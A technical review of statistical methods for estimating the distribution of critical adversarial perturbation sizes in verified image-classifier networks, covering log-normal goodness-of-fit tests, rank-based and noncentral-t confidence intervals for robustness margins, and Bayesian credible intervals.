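Bosman and colleagues used complete verification on twelve conventionally trained, fully connected MNIST networks, with 76 to 100 correctly classified test images per network. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 0.05 level did not reject the log-normal for any of the networks except net_256x4.

This does not rule out the normal distribution, because a sample can pass tests for both. On the training images, net_256x2 has a mean ε* of 0.037 and a standard deviation of 0.015. A normal and a log-normal curve with these two values never differ by more than about 0.08, and with 99 images the test rejects a fit only when the gap is at least about 0.136. The evidence against the normal distribution is stronger for nn, which has a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.022. A normal distribution with these values would give almost 9%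 of the images an ε* below zero, or about 7 of the 80 in the sample.

### How much the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect

The test compares the step function F_n of the sample with a proposed distribution F and finds the largest vertical gap between them,

D = max |F_n(ε) − F(ε)|.

If F is the true distribution, D exceeds roughly 1.36/√n in only 5% of samples of n inputs. For n = 100 this limit is 0.136. The test rejects F at the 0.05 level when D is above the limit. A smaller D means only that the sample is compatible with F.

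Many wrong distributions are compatible with a sample of 100 images. The Weibull and log-normal curves in the table above differ by at most 0.041, less than a third of the limit at that sample size. A sample of 100 that fits the log-normal curve within the limit would therefore often fit the Weibull curve too. The limit shrinks to 0.041 only at about 1,100 images.

The limit of 1.36/√n is also valid only if the analyst fixed F before seeing the data. If the analyst estimates μ and σ from the same images, the fitted curve follows the sample more closely than the true one does, which makes D smaller. In 1967 Hubert Lilliefors computed corrected limits for the normal distribution, which also work for the log-normal if the analyst first takes logarithms of the data. For 100 images the corrected limit is about 0.089, and a gap of 0.103 is significant at the 0.01 level. Bosman and colleagues describe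 the standard statistic and mention no correction, although they fitted the log-normal curves they plot to the same 100 images. A fitted log-normal passes too easily under the standard limit, so some of the eleven networks might fail the corrected test. A rejection under the standard limit is more convincing because that test is lenient.

Grid values distort the test in the opposite direction, because F_n jumps at each grid point while F rises smoothly. If a share J of the images has the same recorded value, F_n and F differ by at least J/2 on one side of the jump, for any continuous F. The effect is moderate for the conventional MNIST networks. At the peak of network A's density, about 4% of the inputs fall within one grid step of 0.002.

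The test is weakest in the lower tail, which matters most for a robustness margin. It requires the same gap of 0.136 everywhere to reject a model, although F_n varies much less from sample to sample near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Suppose that 18 of 100 images lie below the model's 5% margin. The model predicts 5, and under it the chance of 18 or more is below one in 100,000. The gap at that point is only 0.13, so the test may still not reject the model.

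net_256x6 looks like a real case in the published statistics. On the training images, its ε* has a mean of 0.071, a standard deviation of 0.035 and a smallest recorded value of 0.001. A recorded value of 0.001 normally means that ε* lies between 0.001 and 0.003. A log-normal with this mean and standard deviation gives a value below 0.003 a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. Fitting the curve to the logarithms, with the fragile image included, makes it wider and raises the probability to roughly one in a million per image. The chance of finding at least one such value among 97 images is still less than one in 10,000. Yet net_256x6 is among the eleven networks that passed. The verification may have timed out and left a wide interval with 0.001 as its lower end, so the obvious next step is to verify this image again.

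Bosman and colleagues also measured 400 further training images for five of the networks. The new samples did not differ significantly from the old ones, but the test now rejected the log-normal, including for the four networks that had passed with 100 images. They attribute this to the test, which they call overly conservative for large samples, especially with discrete data, but a conservative test usually means one that rejects too rarely. The simpler explanation is that the larger sample revealed an existing departure from the log-normal. The grid contributes to the rejections, but probably not enough to explain them. For relu_9_200, one of the five networks, a grid step holds at most about 3% of the images, which is below the test's limit of 0.068 for 400 images.

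So the log-normal is best treated as a convenient approximation for these networks. A departure from it that takes 400 images to detect hardly affects an estimate of the median, but it may greatly affect an estimate of a 1% margin.

### Other networks and adversarial training

Bosman and colleagues repeated the test on more architectures and training methods. Each cell below gives the result on training images, then on test images. "Passed" means that the test did not reject the log-normal.

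| Network | Conventional training | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nn | passed / passed | rejected / rejected | rejected / rejected |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | passed / passed | rejected / rejected | passed / rejected |
| MNIST, convSmall | rejected / rejected | – | passed / passed |
| MNIST, convMedG | rejected / rejected | – | rejected / rejected |
| CIFAR-10, 7_1024 | passed / rejected | passed / passed | rejected / rejected |
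| CIFAR-10, conv_big | rejected / passed | passed / passed | passed / passed |
| CIFAR-10, resnet_4b | invalid | passed / passed | – |
| GTSRB, 6_256 | rejected / rejected | passed / passed | passed / passed |
| GTSRB, 7_1024 | rejected / rejected | passed / rejected | rejected / rejected |

The PGD column for convMedG covers two networks, trained at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, and both failed. A convSmall network trained with DiffAI, which trains against an approximation of everything an attacker could do, passed on training images but failed on test images. All tests on the two convolutional GTSRB architectures were invalid, because some recorded values were zero and a log-normal variable is always positive.

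The test rejected the log-normal for 10 of 17 adversarially trained networks on test images, but for only 7 of the same 17 on training images. The statement that most adversarially trained networks depart from a log-normal therefore holds only on test images. Some conventionally trained networks also depart from it. Outside the twelve fully connected MNIST networks, the test was valid for six conventionally trained networks and rejected the log-normal for five of them on test images. The sixth, conv_big, passed, but its mean recorded ε* rounds to zero, so this is weak evidence that the log-normal fits.

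Several other passes are weak. After FGSM training, the verifier solved only 17 test images for each of the CIFAR-10 networks 7_1024 and resnet_4b. With so few images, a curve can pass the test with a gap of up to 0.32, and almost any smooth curve comes that close. The PGD-trained convSmall passed although time-outs affected 98% of its images and the average verification gap was 0.037, more than eighteen grid steps. For GTSRB 6_256, the lowest value recorded on the test images was zero after either kind of adversarial training, the same problem that invalidated other tests.

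Some rejections are equally hard to interpret. The conventionally trained GTSRB networks have mean recorded values of 0.007 to 0.009, only about two steps on their grid of 0.0039, so most images must share a handful of values. If about 30% of the test images have the same value, the test rejects every continuous distribution. Adversarial training raised the mean for GTSRB 6_256 to between 0.023 and 0.027, which spreads the images over more grid points. This wider spread alone might explain why Bosman and colleagues found that the conventionally trained version failed the test and the adversarially trained ones passed, the opposite of the pattern on MNIST.

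The clearest evidence that adversarial training changes the distribution's shape comes from the two fully connected MNIST networks, where the verification gaps are small. FGSM training with perturbations of size 0.2 led to mean values on test images of 0.174 for nn and 0.223 for relu_4_1024. PGD training with perturbations of size 0.3 led to means of 0.268 and 0.290. The means were close to the training radius, which makes sense because training penalises errors within the radius but does not reward robustness beyond it. It therefore raises the values of many inputs to about the radius, while the inputs on which it fails keep lower values. The result would be a cluster near the radius with a long left tail. The PGD-trained nn does have a test image with a recorded value of only 0.007.

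The mean of a log-normal always exceeds its median, but for the PGD-trained network the order seems to be reversed. The network classifies 80.2% of the test images correctly, and 51.9% under a PGD attack of size 0.3, so the attack failed on about 65% of the correctly classified images. If the attack's estimates of the critical sizes are close to the true ones, the median is above 0.3, while the mean is 0.268. This is only a strong hint, because another attack of the same size might succeed where this one failed. A Weibull with a large k would be natural to try here.

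Training at a larger radius does not always raise the mean much. For convMedG, the mean was 0.127 after conventional training, 0.133 after training at a radius of 0.1, and 0.288 after training at 0.3. The second value is very uncertain because the average verification gap was 0.053.

### Better checks of the fit

A quantile plot shows whether a family fits the data and, if it doesn't, which values it fits badly. The analyst sorts the n measured values of ε, gives the i-th smallest the probability p = (i − 0.5)/n, and plots ln ε against the p-quantile of the standard normal. If the data are log-normal, the points lie near a straight line with slope σ and intercept μ. Weibull data give a nearly straight line when ln ε is plotted against ln(−ln(1 − p)), and log-logistic data give one when it is plotted against ln(p/(1 − p)).

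The left end of the plot shows the fragile inputs, which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is barely sensitive to. In a sample of 100 from network A, the smallest value should be near 0.011, while the Weibull curve with the same quartiles puts it near 0.005. Drawing each input as a bar spanning its interval shows whether time-outs could explain a bend in the line.

To get a valid p-value in spite of fitted parameters and grid values, the analyst can simulate the whole procedure, a method known as the parametric bootstrap:

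1. Fit the log-normal to the real sample and compute D.
2. Draw an artificial sample of the same size from the fitted log-normal and round it down to the same grid.
3. Fit a new log-normal to the artificial sample and compute its D.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.

The p-value is the share of artificial samples whose D is at least as large as the real sample's. Replacing D with the Anderson-Darling statistic, which gives more weight to gaps in the tails, makes the test more sensitive to fragile inputs. The test needs no further verification queries, so it takes minutes, whereas the measurements took weeks.

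A comparison of likelihoods answers a different question, namely which of several families fits best. The usual score is Akaike's information criterion,

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of fitted parameters and L is the maximised likelihood. A lower score is better. All five families here have two parameters, so the one with the highest likelihood wins. For censored values, L is the product of the interval probabilities F(b) − F(a).

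This comparison can separate families that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test cannot. If ε* is log-normal, the log-likelihood of the best-fitting Weibull is lower by an average of 0.081 per exactly measured image, whatever μ and σ are. With 100 images the expected difference is 8.1, or 16 points of AIC, and the log-normal has the lower AIC in about 95% of samples. The gamma family is harder to distinguish from the log-normal. For network A the expected difference with 100 images is 2.0, or 4 points of AIC, and the wrong family has the lower AIC much more often.

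A single fragile image can outweigh much of this evidence. For net_256x6, the recorded value of 0.001 is about a thousand times more probable under a Weibull with the same mean and standard deviation than under the widened log-normal, a difference of about 7 in log-likelihood. It is therefore worth rechecking the smallest values before choosing a family by AIC. AIC only compares the candidates with each other, so a quantile plot or a bootstrap test is also needed to check whether any of them fits well.

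Cross-validation scores each family on images that were not used to fit it. The analyst splits the images into, say, five groups, fits each family to four of them, and sums ln(F(b) − F(a)) over the images in the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each group has been held out once. A family's score drops sharply if it assigns almost no probability to a held-out fragile image.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, used cross-validation to choose among Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic models for robustness data from conversations. After each of nine large language models had answered a question correctly, they sent it up to eight adversarial follow-up messages and recorded the turn at which the answer became wrong. They treated conversations with no error by the eighth turn as censored, much like an image with no adversarial example at any tested size. On held-out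 conversations, the three families had almost the same prediction error, with integrated Brier scores of 0.180 for the Weibull and log-normal and 0.187 for the log-logistic.

The result does not carry over to ε*, but the near-tie shows a risk in choosing a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, averaged here over all turns. It barely changes if a model gives a rare event a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand. For robustness margins, a logarithmic score is better because it is sensitive to this difference.

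### Why a log-normal might arise, and why it might fail

One tentative explanation from Bosman and colleagues is that the gradient may loosely influence the size of ε*, though they say the precise effect is unknown. Chmiel and colleagues had earlier found that the gradients of conventionally trained networks are close to log-normal.

A rough calculation shows how such a link could work. Let L be the lead of the correct class over its closest rival at an input, and let G be the sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient over all pixels. If the network is nearly linear around the input, changing every pixel by ε lowers the lead by at most εG. The lead therefore reaches zero at about

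ε* ≈ L / G, so that ln ε* ≈ ln L − ln G.

If ln L and ln G are jointly normal across inputs, ln ε* is also normal, so ε* is log-normal. However, Chmiel and colleagues studied the individual gradients that a network computes during training. Their results don't show whether G is log-normal across images or how L is distributed. Measuring both distributions would take little compute, since neither needs a verifier.

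The same formula suggests that the log-normal fails for extremely fragile inputs. A network that makes some mistakes has inputs on both sides of its decision boundary. If the inputs are spread smoothly across the boundary, some correctly classified ones lie arbitrarily close to it, and the share F(ε) is roughly proportional to ε when ε is very small. A log-normal falls to zero much faster as ε shrinks. The proportional part of the curve may cover so few inputs that a sample of 100 would not show it, especially if the network is accurate. None of the studies discussed here tests this argument.

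Differences between classes are another reason for a poor fit, and these have been measured. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured ε* for 100 test images of each digit on three conventionally trained MNIST networks. They compared each pair of digits with a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two step functions. Of the 45 pairs, 33 differed significantly at the 0.05 level for net, 36 for relu_4_1024 and 38 for net_256x4. Chance alone would produce two or three. net_256x4, which had the most differing pairs, is also the network that failed the log-normal test, but three networks are too few to establish a link.

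If class c makes up a share w_c of the correctly classified inputs and has the distribution function F_c, the whole network has the mixture

F(ε) = Σ w_c F_c(ε).

A mixture of different log-normal distributions is not log-normal, so if the classes have different log-normal distributions of robustness, the distribution for the whole network cannot be exactly log-normal.

A class may contain further subgroups. The same study measured how far an image of a 9 must change before a network classifies it as a particular other digit. When that digit was 6, the distances appeared to form three clusters, which the study does not explain. ε* is the smallest of nine such distances, one for each wrong digit, and the digit with the smallest distance can differ between images.

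With a small sample, a test can miss even a strong mixture. Suppose half of a network's robustness values come from a log-normal with median 0.025 and half from one with median 0.075, both with σ = 0.3. The density has two separate peaks on a logarithmic scale, but the cumulative curve of a single log-normal with the same mean and standard deviation of the logarithms stays within 0.09 of the true one. The standard test will usually accept the single log-normal with 100 images and reject it with 400, when the largest gap allowed is 0.068. This matches what happened when Bosman and colleagues enlarged their samples, although other departures from a log-normal would produce the same pattern.

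## How does a sample give a confidence interval for one network?

A network's 5% robustness margin, the perturbation size that 95% of its inputs withstand, is a quantile of an unknown distribution. An analyst can build a confidence interval for it by calculating how many sampled inputs should have margins below it. This requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. Assuming a family such as the log-normal gives a narrower interval, if the assumption holds. Kielhöfer and colleagues described both methods for neural networks and compared them on three MNIST networks.

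### An interval from ranks

Suppose the analyst draws n inputs independently, measures ε* exactly for each, and sorts the values. Let ε*(k) be the k-th smallest value and ε_p the margin. By the definition of the margin, each value has probability p of falling below ε_p, so the number B of values below ε_p follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p. With n = 100 and p = 5%, B is 5 on average but varies from sample to sample.

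The margin is above the l-th smallest value if at least l inputs fall below the margin. It is below the u-th smallest value if fewer than u inputs do. So

P(ε*(l) ≤ ε_p ≤ ε*(u)) = P(l ≤ B ≤ u − 1).

The right-hand side depends only on n, p and the two ranks, so the confidence level is the same for every continuous distribution of ε*. For this reason, Meeker, Hahn and Escobar call such intervals distribution-free in *Distribution-Free Statistical Intervals*, the 2017 textbook chapter that Kielhöfer and colleagues follow.

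For n = 100, B is 0 or 1 in 3.7% of samples and 11 or more in 1.1%. The interval from the 2nd to the 11th smallest value therefore contains the 5% margin in the remaining 95.1% of samples. In a typical sample from the invented network A, this interval runs from about 0.014 to 0.022, and the true 5% margin is 0.018.

The two kinds of error differ in frequency. In 3.7% of samples the whole interval lies above the true margin, so the network looks more robust than it is. This is the worse error for a safety claim. An analyst who wants to limit this error to 2.5% of samples has to start the interval at the smallest value, which raises the overall confidence to 98.3%.

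### The minimum of 72 inputs

In a small sample, even the smallest value may lie above the 5% margin, in which case no interval between two sample values contains the margin. This happens when none of the n inputs falls below the margin, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. A two-sided 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so 0.95ⁿ must be below 0.025. It is 0.0262 for 71 inputs and 0.0249 for 72, so an interval between two sample values needs at least 72 inputs to meet this standard.

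If only the total error matters, 59 inputs are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. The interval can then run from the smallest value to the 10th smallest, and when it misses the true value, it nearly always overstates the margin.

The rule that Kielhöfer and colleagues give for choosing the ranks does not take this minimum into account. For the lower rank, they take the smallest k for which P(B ≤ k) is at least 2.5% and add one. *Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles* (2016), a tutorial with simulations, uses the same k without adding one. The difference is a single rank, but it has a large effect in small samples:

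| Inputs | Ranks by Kielhöfer and colleagues' rule | Actual confidence | Ranks with the lower one reduced by 1 | Actual confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 3 | 39.0% | zero to 3 | 98.8% |
| 20 | 1 to 4 | 62.6% | zero to 4 | 98.4% |
| 50 | 1 to 7 | 91.1% | zero to 7 | 98.8% |
| 71 | 1 to 9 | 96.5% | zero to 9 | 99.1% |
| 72 | 2 to 9 | 87.1% | 1 to 9 | 96.5% |
| 100 | 2 to 11 | 95.1% | 1 to 11 | 98.3% |
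| 200 | 5 to 17 | 95.0% | 4 to 17 | 96.7% |

"Zero" means that the interval starts at a perturbation size of zero because no sample value is low enough to be its lower end. Zero is always a valid lower end, since ε* cannot be negative, but the interval then gives only an upper bound on the network's robustness.

Kielhöfer and colleagues say their interval has at least the nominal confidence. By the binomial formula, this is true for 100 inputs but false for 10, 20, 50 or 72. Going from 71 inputs to 72 lowers the confidence from 96.5% to 87.1%, because the lower end of the interval moves from the smallest value in the sample to the second smallest.

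Many safety claims, such as "at least 95% of inputs withstand a perturbation of this size", need only a lower bound. The smallest of 59 values gives such a bound with 95% confidence, and the second smallest of 100 gives one with 96.3% confidence. Stricter margins need far more data. A two-sided interval around the 1% margin takes at least 368 inputs, because 0.99ⁿ must be below 0.025.

Meeting these minimums takes a long time. *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Kielhöfer, 2024), a master's thesis on the same three networks, reports that about 1,000 images took 4,049 hours for net and 10,792 hours for relu_4_1024. At those rates, 72 images would take roughly 290 to 780 hours, and 368 images would take roughly 1,500 to 4,000 hours.

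### Interpolation, grids and time-outs

Ranks are whole numbers, so an interval with at least 95% confidence usually has more than 95%. To get closer to 95%, the analyst can interpolate between neighbouring values. Hettmansperger and Sheather developed this method for the median, and Nyblom extended it to other quantiles. It is the default in the EnvStats routine *Estimate Quantiles of a Distribution Nonparametrically*, written for the statistical language R. For the 5% margin and 100 inputs, the method puts the lower end of the interval about nine tenths of the way from the smallest value to the second smallest, and the upper end one tenth of the way from the 10th smallest to the 11th.

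The simulations in *Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles* support interpolation. With 25 values from a normal distribution and a nominal level of 95%, the exact interval for the 80% quantile covered the true value in 97.9% of samples, and the interpolated interval did so in 95.0%. A simple bootstrap, which resamples the data and reports the middle 95% of the resulting quantiles, covered the true value in 92.0%. The bootstrap fell short of the nominal level in all four simulation settings. None of them included a quantile as extreme as 5%, but the bootstrap is unlikely to do better there, since it can't produce a value below the smallest one in the sample.

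Measurements on a grid have ties, so the equation above becomes an inequality. According to EnvStats, the binomial formula then gives a lower bound on the confidence, so the analyst won't overstate it. However, the interval is now for the 5% quantile of the recorded values, which is slightly lower than the margin itself if the analyst records the largest size proved robust.

The rank method also works when time-outs leave the verifier with a range for each input instead of an exact value. The analyst can use the l-th smallest lower end as the lower limit and the u-th smallest upper end as the upper limit. This interval always contains the one the true values would give, so it keeps at least its stated confidence, whatever caused the time-outs. In his thesis, Kielhöfer did this for a grid with steps of 0.002, which only meant reducing the lower limit by 0.002.

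### The log-normal interval

The parametric method works with the logarithms y = ln ε*, which are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ if ε* is log-normal. The logarithm of the margin is then

θ = μ + z_p σ,

where z_p, the standard normal quantile, is −1.645 for p = 5%. The analyst does not know μ and σ but can compute the sample mean ȳ and the sample standard deviation s, with n − 1 in the denominator. The estimate ȳ + z_p s is uncertain for two reasons, because ȳ differs from μ and s differs from σ.

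A single ratio captures both errors:

T = (ȳ − θ) / (s/√n).

To find its distribution, divide the numerator and the denominator by σ/√n. The numerator becomes Z − z_p√n, where Z = √n(ȳ − μ)/σ is a standard normal variable. The denominator becomes s/σ, which equals √(V/(n − 1)), where V follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, that of a sum of n − 1 squared standard normal variables. For a normal sample, Z and V are independent. As Scholz (2008), in *Applications of the Noncentral t–Distribution*, explains, a ratio of the form

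(Z + δ) / √(V/f)

has by definition a noncentral t distribution with f degrees of freedom and noncentrality parameter δ. It is the familiar Student's t distribution with a shift δ added in the numerator. Here f = n − 1 and δ = −z_p√n. Neither depends on μ or σ, so the analyst can look up the range of T without knowing them.

For n = 100 and p = 5%, δ is 16.4, and the middle 95% of the distribution of T runs from about 13.7 to 19.9. Solving for θ gives

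ȳ − 1.99 s ≤ θ ≤ ȳ − 1.37 s.

Exponentiating the two endpoints gives the interval for the margin. If a sample from network A has ȳ = −3.2 and s = 0.5, the interval runs from exp(−4.19) to exp(−3.89), or roughly 0.015 to 0.021.

Kielhöfer and colleagues use this interval, but their printed formula mistakenly defines the mean and standard deviation with ε* instead of ln ε*. They write that logarithms are taken first, so they must have meant ln ε*. The formula as printed would put the 5% margin of network A at about 1.00 to 1.01, which is as large as the change from black to white. It also divides by n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation. This makes s too small by 0.5% with 100 inputs and by 5% with 10, which moves both ends of the interval upwards.

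A simpler formula takes the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. Shieh (2018), in *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman's approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement*, compared such symmetric intervals with the exact one and advised against them. Their overall coverage can be close to 95%, but both ends are misplaced. On blood pressure data from 85 people, the exact interval for the 2.5% quantile was −62.95 to −48.38 mmHg, and the widely used approximation was about 1 mmHg higher at both ends. For the margin of network A, the same approximation gives an interval of 0.0154 to 0.0209, compared with 0.0151 to 0.0205 for the exact method. The error is small with 100 inputs, but it overstates robustness.

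The noncentral t interval is exact only when the values are measured exactly. If the verification gaps are wide, the analyst can use the likelihood for censored values instead. For each candidate margin q, the analyst sets μ = ln q − z_p σ, which makes q the p-quantile of the distribution, and finds the σ that maximizes the likelihood. An approximate 95% interval contains every q whose maximized log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. This method needs reasonably large samples, and it still assumes that the time-outs carry no extra information about ε*.

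### How much narrower the log-normal interval is

Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the widths of the two intervals on net, net_256x4 and relu_4_1024. They chose net because it had the largest minimum ε* in earlier measurements, relu_4_1024 because it had the largest average, and net_256x4 as a more typical case. For each network, they had measured ε* on about 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and kept the values for correctly classified images. They then drew samples of between 10 and 850 of these values with replacement, 1,000 samples for each size, and computed both intervals from every sample.

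With fewer than 20 inputs, the rank interval was narrower on average, but its width ranged from almost zero to 0.04. As the sample grew, the log-normal interval became narrower than the rank interval on all three networks. From about 100 inputs on, the ranges containing the middle 95% of each method's widths hardly overlapped.

The rank interval is narrow in tiny samples only because it falls well short of 95% confidence, so its narrowness is not an advantage. For 10 inputs, Kielhöfer and colleagues' rule gives an interval from the smallest value to the third smallest, which contains the margin in only 39% of samples. They consider the method unreliable for such small samples because the interval's width varies so much, but its low coverage is the more basic problem. They also attribute jagged artefacts in their curves to the discreteness of the binomial distribution, which makes the lower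 rank jump between 71 and 72 inputs, for example.

From their experiments, Kielhöfer and colleagues conclude that the log-normal method performs comparably with about half as much data. Theory predicts almost exactly this for a distribution that really is log-normal. In large samples, the variance of the estimated log margin is

(σ²/n)(1 + z_p²/2)

for the log-normal fit and

(σ²/n) · p(1 − p)/φ(z_p)²

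for the sample quantile, where φ is the standard normal density. For the 5% margin the two factors are 2.35 and 4.47, so the sample quantile needs 1.9 times as many inputs for the same precision. For network A, a typical log-normal interval from 100 inputs is 0.0054 wide. A typical rank interval is 0.0078 wide with 100 inputs and 0.0053 with 200.

The log-normal fit saves more inputs further out in the tail. At the 1% margin, the sample quantile needs 3.8 times as many inputs as the fit, but the fit also relies more on its assumed shape there.

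### Testing the claim of accuracy

A narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true margin as often as it should. Kielhöfer and colleagues conclude that the log-normal interval is accurate, even with 10 inputs. They use the rank interval from 850 values as the "ground truth". For each sample size, they plot a band from the 2.5% quantile of the 1,000 lower limits to the 97.5% quantile of the 1,000 upper limits. They call an estimator accurate if this band overlaps the ground-truth interval, and it did on all three networks.

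This criterion is much weaker than 95% coverage. Only 2.5% of the upper limits lie above the top of the band, so if the true margin is just below the top, the band includes it but only slightly more than 2.5% of the individual intervals do. For network A and 100 inputs, the band would run from about 0.013 to 0.024, twice the width of a typical interval. If the true margin were 0.023 instead of 0.018, about 95% of the intervals would exclude it, and the method would still count as accurate.

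Kielhöfer and colleagues find that both estimators tend to be accurate with 10 inputs. But the binomial distribution alone implies that the rank interval covers the margin in 39% of samples of this size. An accuracy criterion that this interval meets can't show that the log-normal interval has 95% coverage.

When the samples come from a fixed pool, one could measure coverage without new verification queries. The pool's 5% quantile is known exactly, so one can count how many of the 1,000 log-normal intervals contain it. The count would show whether the log-normal assumption distorts the interval for that pool.

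The test would not show how well the pool represents the network's other inputs, because the samples and the reference interval all come from the same 1,000 or so images. If these images happen to include unusually few fragile ones, the estimates and the reference are wrong in the same direction and still agree. The pool is large enough to make a gross error unlikely. For a network like A, the rank interval from 1,000 values runs from about 0.017 to 0.019. But the test would not detect an error of that size, nor would it detect errors in the recorded values, for example from time-outs.

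In his thesis a year earlier, Kielhöfer applied a stricter test and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each network, he built 100 Bayesian intervals from about 30 images each, also assuming a log-normal distribution, and checked whether each interval overlapped the rank interval from about 1,000 images. Of the 100 intervals, 95 overlapped for net, 86 for relu_4_1024 and 81 for net_256x4. He concluded that robustness distributions are close to log-normal, but that the log-normal assumption is too strong for reliable estimates.

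If the reference interval contains the true margin, every interval that contains the true margin must overlap the reference. The share of intervals that overlap it is therefore an upper limit on coverage, so at most about 81% of the intervals for net_256x4 contained the true margin, and perhaps far fewer. The log-normal assumption may not be the only reason for the low coverage, because the algorithm also had an unusual stopping rule. Because of that rule, the result also does not carry over directly to the noncentral t interval.

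The reference values are in doubt. In the thesis, the reference interval is 0.017 to 0.025 for net_256x4 and 0.007 to 0.015 for relu_4_1024, so net_256x4 has the larger margin. Kielhöfer and colleagues (2025) report the opposite order. The two works describe slightly different ways of selecting images, but the intervals are so far apart that a difference in the data or the labels is a more likely explanation.

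The experiments also cover only three networks, a limitation Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge. All three are small, fully connected MNIST networks trained conventionally rather than adversarially. When Bosman and colleagues used test images, they rejected the log-normal for most of their adversarially trained networks.

### The result for net_256x4

Bosman and colleagues had rejected the log-normal for only one of the twelve conventionally trained MNIST networks, net_256x4. Its log-normal intervals still overlapped the reference at every sample size. This could be taken as evidence that using a wrong family does little harm.

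It does show that the log-normal estimate of this network's 5% margin was not badly wrong. With 850 inputs, the band and the reference interval are both fairly narrow. If the values of ε* are about as spread out as in network A, an error of more than about one sixth in the estimated margin would have separated them. This result is also consistent with the rejection, because a curve that fits badly in the middle of the distribution can still pass close to the correct 5% quantile.

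The result does not show that the intervals for net_256x4 have 95% coverage. If the distribution family is wrong, the centre of the interval is shifted by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows, while the interval narrows. Suppose a network resembles A except that the log-normal fit puts its margin 10% too low. With 100 inputs, about 72% of the nominal 95% intervals would contain the true margin. With 850 inputs, only about 2% would, although the band would still overlap the reference. The rank interval does not have this problem, because it narrows around the true quantile as the sample grows.

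Kielhöfer and colleagues also report results only for the 5% margin, but a log-normal and a family with a heavier lower tail differ most at smaller margins. A pool of 1,000 images has only about 10 values below the 1% margin, which would still be enough for a rough check of the log-normal estimate against a rank interval.

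## How does a Bayesian analysis give a credible interval?

A credible interval comes from the posterior, the updated distribution that the analyst gets by multiplying the prior by the likelihood.

Few researchers have analysed critical perturbation sizes this way. Kielhöfer did so in his master's thesis, but a year later he and his colleagues used the noncentral t interval instead. Most robustness papers with "Bayesian" in the title, such as *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) and *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), study networks whose weights have a probability distribution, which is a different subject. The analysis below therefore mostly applies standard Bayesian statistics to ε*, and the numbers for network A are worked examples, not published measurements.

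### Robust accuracy at one perturbation size

Suppose k out of n independently drawn inputs withstand every perturbation up to some size ε. If the network's robust accuracy at ε is r, the likelihood of this count is proportional to

r^k (1 − r)^(n−k).

The usual prior for a share is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to r^(a−1) (1 − r)^(b−1). Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution,

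Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally plausible in advance.

If 93 of 100 inputs are robust, the posterior is Beta(94, 8), and its middle 95% runs from 0.86 to 0.97. These numbers roughly match relu_4_1024 at ε = 0.012.

For 100 robust inputs out of 100, roughly the result for net at the same perturbation size, the posterior is Beta(101, 1), whose distribution function is r^101. Its 2.5% quantile is 0.025^(1/101) = 0.964, and its 97.5% quantile is 0.9997. Even though all 100 tested inputs were robust, 3% of the network's inputs could plausibly fail at this perturbation size. The interval excludes 1, where the density is highest, only because it cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end. A one-sided interval from 0.971 to 1 also contains 95% of the probability and makes more sense for a safety claim.

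Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples are approximately normal. If the score is perfect, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is a single point. Inverting the exact binomial test gives a frequentist alternative. *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (2024) uses that test to assess probabilistic robustness.

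| Method | 93 of 100 robust | 100 of 100 robust |
|---|---|---|
| Share ± 1.96 standard errors | 0.88 to 0.98 | 1 to 1 |
| Exact binomial interval | 0.86 to 0.97 | 0.964 to 1 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.86 to 0.97 | 0.964 to 0.9997 |
| Beta posterior, prior Beta(½, ½) | 0.87 to 0.97 | 0.975 to nearly 1 |

The last row uses another common prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. This hardly changes the result when 93 of the 100 inputs are robust. When all 100 are robust, it lowers the largest plausible share of failures from 3.6% to 2.5%. The prior has more effect in this case because the sample contains no failures.

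Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmark results for language models. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the simple formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while those from a uniform prior came close to 95%. This comparison favours the Bayesian method, because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the prior itself, which guarantees that credible intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also kept the uniform prior but simulated models that mostly do well or mostly do badly, and the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as those from the simple formula. These tests are more relevant to robust accuracy, which is often close to 1 at small perturbation sizes.

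Time-outs make the number of robust inputs uncertain. If the verifier proves 93 inputs robust, finds adversarial examples for 4 and times out on 3, the true number is between 93 and 96. Combining the lower end of the interval for 93 with the upper end of the interval for 96 gives a range of 0.86 to 0.98, which is valid whatever caused the time-outs.

### The posterior for a log-normal distribution

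To use the measured values themselves and not only a count, the analyst can model the whole distribution. With ȳ and s again standing for the sample mean and standard deviation of ln ε*, the likelihood under a log-normal model is proportional to

σ^(−n) exp(−[(n − 1)s² + n(ȳ − μ)²] / (2σ²)).

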